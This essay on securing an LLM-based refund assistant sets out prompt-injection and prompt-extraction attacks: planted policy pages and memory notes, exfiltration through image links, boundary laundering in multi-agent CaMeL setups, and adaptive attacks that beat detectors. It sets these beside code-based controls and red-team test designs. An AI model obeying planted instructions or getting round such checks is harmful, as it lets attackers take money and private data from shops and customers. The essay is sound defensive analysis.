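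**The model can use references instead of secret values.** If a customer wants a refund on her usual card, the model doesn't need the card number. The application can call it "payment method A" in the model's input and substitute the real details when it makes the payment. The code must check that the reference belongs to the logged-in customer, or an attacker could ask for someone else's. The model also can't compare values it can't see, so if a claim depends on whether two addresses match, code should compare them and return only "yes" or "no".

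Stored memory should expire when it is no longer needed. A note that a customer returned a toaster in March, for example, has little purpose once the return is complete. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR also limits how long an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form. Expiry also removes false notes planted by an attacker, though if notes last 30 days, the attacker has that long to use them.

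Quarkslab's testers obtained tool calls and safety-classifier results by asking an assistant for raw data. An application can keep this internal state out of its replies by building each one from a short list of permitted fields, so that a request for another format changes only the layout. SecureFlag recommends showing the model only the tools and parameters the task needs, and keeping authorisation requirements and hints about roles out of tool descriptions.

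### Rules enforced in ordinary code

Some data has to reach the model, and some of its requests have to take effect. A deterministic control is a check in ordinary code that gives the same answer for the same request, whatever the model writes. The refund assistant could use six of these controls.

| Control | What the code does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Identity from the login | Attaches the logged-in customer's number to every tool call | Someone using a stolen account |
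| Ownership check | Returns an order only to the customer who placed it | False claims about one's own order |
| Spending limit | Refers a claim to staff if it would take refunds on the order above $200 | False claims below the limit |
| Fixed output format | Accepts only an order reference, an item and a reason from a list | A false reason in the correct format |
| Permitted link destinations | Displays links and images only from approved addresses | Data sent through an approved site that forwards it |
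| Human confirmation | Holds a large refund until an employee approves it | An employee's mistake |

The application has to take a customer's identity from the login because a customer can type anything into the conversation. SecureFlag describes a support chatbot whose system prompt sends users with the tier ID GOLD_42A to a premium agent. An attacker who extracts the prompt can claim to belong to that tier. If the application reads the tier from the customer's account instead, knowing the ID won't get the attacker premium service.

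The service should apply *spending limits* to the total refunded on an order, because a limit of $200 per claim wouldn't stop someone from splitting a $300 claim into two of $150. It must also process claims on the same order one at a time. Otherwise, if two claims arrive together, it could check both before recording either refund, and approve both even though their total exceeds the limit.

Limits should cover an agent's operations as well as its spending. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. He recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on tool calls, and circuit breakers that stop abnormal use.

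*Link restrictions* may not prevent leaks if an approved destination can pass data to other addresses. In EchoLeak, attackers could get data out of Microsoft's Copilot through a permitted Teams service that fetched outside addresses. The shop should therefore approve specific addresses and check whether any of them forwards requests elsewhere.

*Human confirmation* takes employees' time and attention. If the shop handles 500 refunds a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take nearly 17 hours. If 4% exceed the ceiling, reviewing only those 20 would take 40 minutes. The approval screen should take the amount, the order and the earlier refunds directly from the database, because an employee who sees only the model's summary may approve a refund based on the same false claim that led the model to propose it.

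Wilson's recommendations overlap with these. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) lists them as read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests made with the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin also points out that Wilson works for a security company.

### Separating instructions from untrusted data

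These controls check each action when the model requests it. Developers can also restrict how the text a model reads affects the actions it requests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways to isolate an agent's choice of actions from untrusted data, to different degrees.

In the simplest design, the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of tool calls and never sees the results. The refund assistant could turn "Where is my kettle?" into a parcel lookup and let ordinary code display the answer. An instruction planted in the delivery note then can't reach the model, but the assistant also can't explain the note's legitimate contents or use them to decide what to do next.

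The plan-then-execute pattern allows longer tasks. As *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) explains, the agent writes its whole plan before its tools bring in any outside data, and the application doesn't let that data change the plan. If the plan is to find an order and email its delivery date to the customer, a planted note can't add a refund, but it might still change the date in the email. *Design Patterns* notes that this pattern doesn't stop an injection in the user's message, because the agent reads that message before it writes the plan.

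#### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on an earlier two-model design by Willison. In that design, a privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant to read the manufacturer's warranty page and open a claim for order 4471 if the warranty covers cracks. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

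1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the page, ask whether it covers cracks, and open a claim if the answer is yes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the page.
3. The quarantined model reads the page and returns "yes" or "no".
4. The interpreter stores that answer with labels, called capabilities, which record where the information came from and who may read it.
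5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the developer's policies. These are small functions that examine the call, its arguments and their labels, then allow or refuse it.

If the page contains an instruction to refund $500, the program won't issue one, because it has no refund step. The page can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. This holds even if the planted text completely fools the quarantined model.

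The planted text can still make that model answer "yes" when the real warranty excludes cracks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, states that an injection can't add a call but can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

Wrong answers can also contain secrets. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model helps write a reply that the plan sends out, and an injection gets the model to quote private notes in it. The labels exist to prevent this, since a policy can use them to refuse to send a value to anyone who isn't on the value's list of permitted readers.

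Labels that follow data may still miss information that leaks through the assistant's choices. For example, the assistant might send the courier an urgent request if a private staff note calls the customer a frequent complainer, and an ordinary request if it doesn't. Neither request contains the note, but a courier who knows the rule can infer what the note says about the customer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tracking data alone isn't enough for plans that branch on private information.

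#### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this performance as comparable and reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the benchmark's injection attacks.

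Whether a loss of seven percentage points is acceptable depends on the tasks. An office worker may not mind doing an occasional job by hand, but a shop whose assistant fails on an additional 7% of its refunds would need more staff. No one can predict the figure for refunds from AgentDojo's average.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That makes sense when an employee uses an assistant to read other people's emails, but in the refund assistant, the user may be the attacker. If a customer lies about a cracked kettle, the privileged model will write a sensible plan for refunding it. CaMeL can protect an honest customer from a planted page, but the shop still needs its own checks against dishonest customers.

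#### The 2026 successors

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In the test system, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The user had asked for the summary to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but a planted database entry contained an instruction to email a copy to an outside address.

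The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also show that, under mild assumptions, the guarantee fails for any system of this kind with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data.

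The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. They compared three versions on their own benchmark, which extends AgentDojo to several agents.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Ordinary CaMeL already stopped nearly every attack in the benchmark, so Multi-CaMeL's measured improvement is tiny. The extra protection matters more against an attacker who knows about the gap and targets it, as the researchers did. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so their tests cover hijacked plans but not leaks within a legitimate plan. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller with better models and was modest with the strongest of the five tested.

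If the shop later connects its assistant to the courier's claims assistant, it will face the same risk. The shop should then send a customer's delivery note in a separate data field, never inside the instruction to open a claim.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap. CaMeL applies a policy when the program calls a tool, so it may detect a missing approval only after a long task is nearly complete. It also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as "every ticket that the agent opens must eventually close."

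CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of its possible steps and branches before anything runs. A program called a model checker then searches the map for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT prompts the privileged model with a description of the path to get a corrected plan. The shop could use this to reject any plan that pays a refund before checking who owns the order.

The map can't include facts that become available only during the task. CaMeLoT can confirm that a plan checks the price before paying, but CaMeL must still apply the policy to the actual price. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops by allowing for more paths than the program could take, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

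### The refund assistant, rebuilt

The shop can fix its worst problems without all this machinery. It starts by deleting the discount code from rule 11. Instead, the model can request a late-parcel credit for an order. A credit service then checks the courier's delivery record and, if the parcel was late, adds a single-use credit to the customer's account. The model never sees a code, and a customer who persuades it to request a credit for a parcel that arrived on time gets nothing.

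Rule 7 stays in the prompt as information, but the refund service now enforces the ceiling. The model sends it an order reference, an item and a reason from a fixed list. The service takes the customer's identity from the login, confirms that she placed the order, and looks up what she paid for the item. If P is that price and R is the total already refunded on the order, it pays automatically only when

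R + P ≤ $200.

Any other valid claim goes to an employee. The model has no way to specify an amount, so it can't turn $38 into $380.

The shop also limits customers' policy searches to public pages, shortens the order record to four fields, and removes transcripts from the error reports it sends to its supplier. The chat page loads images only from the shop's own server. The red team can then repeat its earlier tests.

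| Test | First version | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| A customer collects rules from ordinary answers | May obtain the discount code | Can still collect rules, but there is no code |
| A policy page announces a $300 exception | The tool pays if the model believes the page | An employee has to approve the claim |
| A tampered order record inflates a price | The tool pays the inflated price | The service uses the payment record |
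| A false memory note grants special terms | The model may approve a large claim | The service doesn't use memory notes |
| A customer asks for a stranger's order | The lookup may return it | The lookup returns nothing |
| A policy page puts order details into an image address | The browser sends them out | The page doesn't load the image |

Customers can still infer the ceiling. Suppose an order contains items that cost $120, $60 and $25. If the service refunds the first two automatically but refers the third to staff, the ceiling must be at least $180 and less than $205. The search is slower than before because customers can no longer name arbitrary amounts. The shop might as well publish the ceiling, since knowing it doesn't help anyone exceed it.

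Dishonest customers can also make false claims below the ceiling. Someone with five orders of $150 each could obtain $750 without a review. An annual limit per account would reduce that to $300, but a fraudster with 100 accounts and enough orders could still take $30,000. Code can limit the loss on each account, but the shop would need other evidence, such as shared addresses or payment cards, to link the accounts.

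Free text also remains a problem. The assistant might promise a $300 refund that the service then refuses, leaving the shop with an angry customer and possibly a legal dispute. The application can prevent that mistake by displaying refund decisions in fixed wording from the service. It can't use fixed wording for every question about cookware, so the model could still tell someone that a cracked pressure cooker is safe.

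### Objections to this approach

**The assistant becomes less useful.** The model can't apply the staff guidance on suspicious claims once it has been removed. The shop could give the guidance to a second model that reads each claim and returns only "pay" or "refer". Customers would never see that model's text, though they could learn a little from its decisions by trying different claims. The shop would have to build and maintain another component, which may cost more than the fraud it prevents.

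Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, makes a broader objection in ReversingLabs' report. He agrees with OWASP's advice in principle but expects companies to respond by adding one approval gate after another. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh each time. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt, and he thinks restricting an agent also limits its ability to find and fix its own weaknesses.

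Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, supports OWASP's advice in the same report because permissions can be deterministic even though the model isn't. The refund service shows how this can answer part of Maccherone's objection, since it checks the request itself and doesn't have to predict how the model will arrive at it. Maccherone is more persuasive about work that has no clear boundary, such as repairing a large program, where almost any change could help or harm. Even there, an agent can look for weaknesses without permission to put its repairs straight into the live service.

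**The policies can be wrong.** If someone sets the refund limit to $2,000 by mistake, the refund service will apply the wrong limit every time. But ordinary code is easier to test than a model. The shop can try claims of $199.99, $200 and $200.01 and expect the same results on every run. It can also require a second employee to approve changes to the limit.

More complex policies are harder to check. CaMeLoT can use a language model to translate a plain-language request into a formal rule. Ordinary code then confirms that the rule refers to real tools, but the rule can pass that check and still not mean what its author intended, in which case proving that a plan follows it gives little protection.

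**Permitted actions can still do harm.** A customer may cancel her own order, so an ownership check won't stop a planted instruction from making the assistant cancel it. The application could show her the order and the consequence in fixed wording and ask her to press a button to confirm. Where possible, it could also make the cancellation reversible for an hour. Asking for confirmation of every minor change would work less well, because people soon learn to press the button without reading.

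Bad advice is harder to contain because the model can give it without special permission. The shop can restrict the assistant to approved wording on dangerous subjects, such as pressure cookers, but only for dangers the shop has anticipated.

Some companies can't keep their secrets entirely out of the model because the prompt is their product. A company might sell a writing coach whose main advantage is a long set of instructions that took a year to refine. It could keep some of the method in ordinary code and send the model only the instructions each request needs. If the prompt has 40 instructions and a typical request needs five, the reply to a typical request can expose at most an eighth of them. A patient competitor could still collect the rest over many requests, so this company has much more reason than the shop to pay for a good detector.

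## What each layer of defence can be relied on for

The company with the valuable writing prompt needs a detector, and a shop that pays refunds needs a spending limit. Few people on either side of the dispute would object to using both, but they disagree about what still works once an attacker has adapted to a defence. Most of the evidence on whether defences hold concerns attacks that plant instructions rather than attacks that steal hidden ones, so it applies more directly to the refund assistant's payments than to the secrecy of its rules.

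### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers used automated attackers that revised their attempts, and also held a competition with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

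Two defences that add wording to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of attacks adapted to the defence. For a model trained to resist injections, the success rate of attacks rose from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks got past three of the four detectors over 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

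Unlike a customer of the shop, these attackers had large computing budgets, and the automated attack on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. None of the 12 defences restricted an agent's actions in code, as CaMeL does, so the study is evidence against detection and training but doesn't establish that restrictions in code work.

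In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much weaker attacker than the 2025 study did. It learned only whether each attempt had worked, and it had six rounds to improve each injection. On GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, its success rate still rose from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspicious text from tool results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another small model. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Weaker attackers therefore succeed less often than those in the 2025 study, but tests with fixed attacks still make defences look better than they are.

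Models themselves have become harder to fool. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks people wrote for a public competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models they tested, withstood this attacker in 66 of 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood it in ten, and three open-weight models each withstood it in one.

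The attacker's goals in that experiment were unrelated but mostly harmless actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure, which gave the models less reason to refuse than a theft would. The researchers had also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, the attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, compared with 99 in 100 without them. But the smaller test used different scenarios, a different attacker model and 25 attempts instead of 320, so it doesn't show how much the outside defences helped.

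### Defences that held

Ma and colleagues found that systems that restrict an agent's actions did better than filters. Progent checks every tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments, and DRIFT and ROPE restrict actions in related ways. Attacks on these three succeeded at most 11% of the time on any type of task. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in the number of ordinary tasks completed.

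The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI cut task completion by a quarter to a half because they removed text that the agent needed, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so the ROPE result in particular needs independent confirmation.

Action checks outperformed filters by the widest margin when the user let a document decide what to do, as in "do everything on my to-do list." On GPT-4o-mini, attacks on such tasks got past three filters 46% to 54% of the time. Planted text on a to-do list can look like any other item, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions can easily miss it. An action check doesn't need to recognise the planted text because it examines the resulting action.

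Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent with a small open model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get round it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The agent's task completion under attack fell from 45% to 27%, a much larger loss than Ma's team measured without attacks. The small model also wrote Progent's rules, which may explain part of the difference. The 2.6% figure comes from one hand-written attack on a weak model. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and it comes from a company that builds agent-security tools.

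*AgentSys* (2026) describes a system in which subordinate agents read outside data and return only values in a fixed format. Automated attackers succeeded less than 1% of the time in three of the four test settings, though the system's designers ran the tests themselves.

The best evidence about hidden instructions comes from Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in an assistant's system prompt and attacked it in rounds of ten messages, revising the messages after each round. Prompt instructions, delimiters and input screening all eventually gave way to nearly complete disclosure, some after 39 rounds and others after as many as 277. A filter in ordinary code, which blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The paper's description of six runs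 of 5,000 attacks would make the total 30,000.)

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers' scoring program, like the filter, searched for exact text. Both would miss a paraphrase or an encoded copy. The researchers acknowledge this, and they didn't test attacks that build over several turns. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

They also removed the filter from an assistant that had every other defence in place. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the highest score was too low for any reply to have contained a complete secret. The filter therefore mattered most when the other defences were weak. For the shop, this is good evidence that a filter written in code can block a known discount code in its original form, but poor evidence that it could stop someone from learning rule 7 through a paraphrase.

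### What each layer limits

| Layer | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | What the model can disclose | Disclosure of anything the task requires |
| Deterministic controls | What the application can do | Misuse of permitted actions, and harmful text |
| Detection | How long an attack lasts and how often it works | Attacks that look like ordinary use |

A developer can check the first two limits by reading the code and its inputs. A detector doesn't offer the same assurance, because a failed attack shows only that those testers didn't get past it in the time they had. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about experiments in general, which can't prove a defence robust by failing to break it.

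Detection is still the only one of the three that can address a rule such as "don't help customers word false claims," but an adaptive attacker may well get past the detector. The shop should assume that some customers will get this help and limit what a false claim can earn them.

### Where the division breaks down

Code can limit actions only if it can distinguish them. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose only tool runs any command on a computer. A check that permits tools by name can't distinguish reading a file from deleting it, since both use the same tool. A developer could instead restrict which files and network addresses the agent can reach, but an agent that repairs software needs broad access.

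On a set of especially successful attacks in that benchmark, extra instructions in the prompt cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate classifiers left it at about 44%. But these attacks came from prepared templates, and the instructions may work less well against adaptive attackers, who had already got past other prompt-based defences in the 2025 study.

Some tasks require the agent to act on outside text. For example, a manufacturer might send the shop a recall notice listing which orders to refund. If the code forbids refunds based on outside documents, the assistant can't process the recall. If the code allows them, a forged notice can trigger payments. An employee could review each refund, but after hundreds of genuine ones might start approving them without checking. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence.

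The low attack rates for Progent and DRIFT partly reflect this difficulty. Ma and colleagues explain that when users let a document determine the action, these systems often allowed only reading. That stopped the attacks, but it would also stop the recall refunds. A shop that measured only attack success could mistake an assistant that can't do its job for a secure one.

An adaptive attacker can also target how an application chooses its rules. Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, and DRIFT uses one to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. When attackers adapted to DRIFT, their success rate on GPT-4o-mini more than doubled, although only to 6.4%. The shop's $200 limit avoids this weakness because a person wrote it and no conversation can change it.

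*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. This required additional checks that estimate whether what the screen shows is genuine, and attacks evaded even the strictest version. An application built mostly from fixed rules can therefore still depend on a guess at one important step.

### The refund assistant's remaining risk

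Suppose 1,000 hostile sessions reach the rebuilt refund assistant. The detector stops 95% of them, and the model refuses 80% of the rest. The number that get past both is

1,000 × (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.80) = 10.

This calculation assumes that the model is as likely to refuse an attack the detector missed as one the detector caught. An attack worded like an ordinary request might get past both the detector and the model. If the model refuses only 40% of the attacks that the detector misses, 30 sessions remain.

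Testing the detector and the model separately can't distinguish these cases.

| Result for the 1,000 sessions | Failures unrelated | Failures overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Detector stops it; model would have refused | 760 | 780 |
| Detector stops it; model would have complied | 190 | 170 |
| Detector misses it; model refuses | 40 | 20 |
| Detector misses it; model complies | 10 | 30 |

In both columns, the detector stops 950 sessions and the model refuses, or would have refused, 800. From those two totals alone, we can tell only that between zero and 50 sessions get through.

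The evidence doesn't settle which case is more realistic. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that layers help more when they rely on different signals, because the attacker has to defeat all of them at once. In the 2025 study, attackers got past the model and several detectors together. But disguising an attack can weaken it. When Narisetty and colleagues disguised an attack to get round Progent, its success rate on one group of tasks fell from 10.8% to 4.2%, probably because the model was less inclined to follow the softer wording. The shop would have to measure the overlap for its own detector and model.

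The refund service prevents unapproved refunds above $200 in all 30 sessions. It doesn't prevent disclosure in text or false claims of $200 or less. To see what each layer contributes, suppose that every session contains a false claim on a different order and that each successful claim earns the full $200.

| Layers at work | Sessions that succeed | Paid without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit alone | 1,000 | $200,000 |
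| Refund limit and model | 200 | $40,000 |
| All three, failures overlap | 30 | $6,000 |
| All three, failures unrelated | 10 | $2,000 |

The limit caps the loss per order, while the model and the detector reduce the number of losses, so even a shop with perfect code checks could save money with a good detector. But 95% is optimistic for this kind of fraud, since a false claim about a cracked kettle reads much like a true one.

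The response to an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. If the shop only ends the session, the attacker can start another. If each session has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent sessions. At 3% per session, the chance is 46%. If the first alarm closes the account, the attacker's chance of succeeding first stays at about 1% or 3%, however many sessions they plan. Most alarms may be false, so the shop can't close an account after each one, but having an employee approve that customer's next refund would remove most of the attacker's advantage from retrying.

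### Detection needs data that minimisation would delete

A session detector needs a record of earlier messages. If the shop handles 5,000 sessions a day and keeps them for 30 days, an intruder could steal 150,000 conversations, many containing addresses and complaints. The medical chatbot described earlier exposed 1,000 patients' conversations in this way, without anyone tricking its model.

An output filter can create a similar problem. The filter that Deep and colleagues tested needs the text of the system prompt, and Nayan and colleagues note that several other defences need the protected content. If the shop has already removed the discount code from the model's input, a filter for it would add an unnecessary copy. The shop should use such filters only for secrets that the model has to receive. If an outside company runs the filter, the shop also sends that company its secrets.

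Separating the stores reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If the model has no tool that can reach the detector's records, a customer can't extract them through conversation. The records are still exposed to dishonest staff, stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws. The shop can also record less, but each way of doing so makes some attacks harder to notice.

**Short retention.** Deleting conversations after 24 hours would reduce the number stored from 150,000 to 5,000. But a customer who asked one question a week for six weeks could collect the same ten rules, and the detector would never have two of the questions at once. Investigators who learned of an attack a week later would have nothing to examine.

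**Embeddings in place of text.** A detector such as AdvGuard compares messages by their embeddings, so the shop could delete the text and keep only the embeddings. An intruder couldn't read them directly, but could embed a guess with the same publicly available model and check whether it matched. Embeddings therefore give little protection to a message with few plausible versions, such as one that gives a customer's street and house number. Staff couldn't read them either, so an employee reviewing an alarm couldn't tell an attack from a complaint. The embeddings would probably still count as personal data, because the shop would link them to an account.

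**Bounded state.** The shop could record only a small summary of each account, such as which of the twelve rules the assistant has already disclosed to that customer. Twelve yes-or-no entries reveal very little about a person and are enough for the six-rule alarm suggested earlier, but they are useless against an attack the shop hasn't anticipated. Another form of bounded state keeps only the most recent messages, but an attacker can then push out the evidence by sending harmless ones.

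For the refund assistant, the twelve entries seem the best compromise. The shop could keep them for months and delete the conversations within days, except those linked to an alarm. A company protecting a valuable prompt might reasonably keep more.

### Testing the layers one at a time

A red team that attacks only the complete application can't tell why an attack failed. The model may have refused, the detector may have blocked the message, or the refund service may have rejected the payment. If the model refused, replacing it could expose weaknesses that the test never reached.

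This problem has already affected published tests. Ma and colleagues found that a standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so every defence they added appeared to work. In one group of tasks in the Progent test, the small model ignored every attack with or without Progent, so the zero success rate doesn't show whether Progent would have stopped a harmful action.

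The shop's red team can avoid this by running three tests with the refund service's checks in place.

| Test | Detectors | Model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors off | Off | Real | How often the model gives way |
| Stand-in | Off | Complies with everything | The most an attacker could obtain |
| Full system | On | Real | What gets through in practice |

The stand-in can be a simple program with the same inputs and tools as the model. It prints everything it receives and attempts every action the team wants to forbid. If the printout contains a staff-only passage, data minimisation has failed. If the program obtains a stranger's order or an unapproved refund of $200.01, a code check has failed. The team doesn't need to write persuasive prompts, and a few runs are usually enough because ordinary code should give the same result each time.

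The team still has to think of the right actions for the stand-in to try. A stand-in that requests one $300 refund won't reveal that two simultaneous claims for $150 can get past the limit. The test measures the worst case, but not how likely it is. The shop can use the result to decide how much it needs a detector. If the stand-in can obtain only public rules and a small refund, an attack that the detector misses does little harm.

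With the detectors off, the team can measure how often the model refuses. It can also run the detectors without letting them block anything and record which messages they would have stopped. Matching that record to the model's refusals gives the four outcomes in the table of 1,000 sessions and shows how much the failures overlap. Alternatively, the team can screen the 1,000 attacks through the detector first and test the model only on the 50 that pass. With 50 attacks, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points for a refusal rate of 80% and 14 for a rate of 40%, small enough to tell the two rates apart.

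The full test must let the detectors block messages again, because an adaptive attacker learns from being blocked. The result depends on the attacker's strength and persistence. Gemini 4 Argon withstood every scenario when Kurakin and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as attackers with 150 attempts, but only 87% of them when Argon attacked itself. In Deep's experiment, none of the added defences had failed completely after 250 attacks, though most did later. The shop should therefore report the attacker model and the number of attempts alongside the success rate. It should also test the full system with honest customers, since a detector that blocked everyone would stop every attack.

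To settle the dispute more generally, researchers would need to remove one layer at a time from the same finished applications, have equally capable attackers hold full conversations with each version, and count the secrets disclosed, money lost and honest tasks left undone. If removing the detector caused large losses even when the applications kept data to a minimum and had sound code checks, there would be a strong case for relying on detection. If losses barely changed, most developers would do better to spend the money on the code.

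Each published experiment covers only part of what these defences can be relied on for. Deep et al. removed a filter but counted only exact text matches, and the tests of Progent measured actions but not disclosures.
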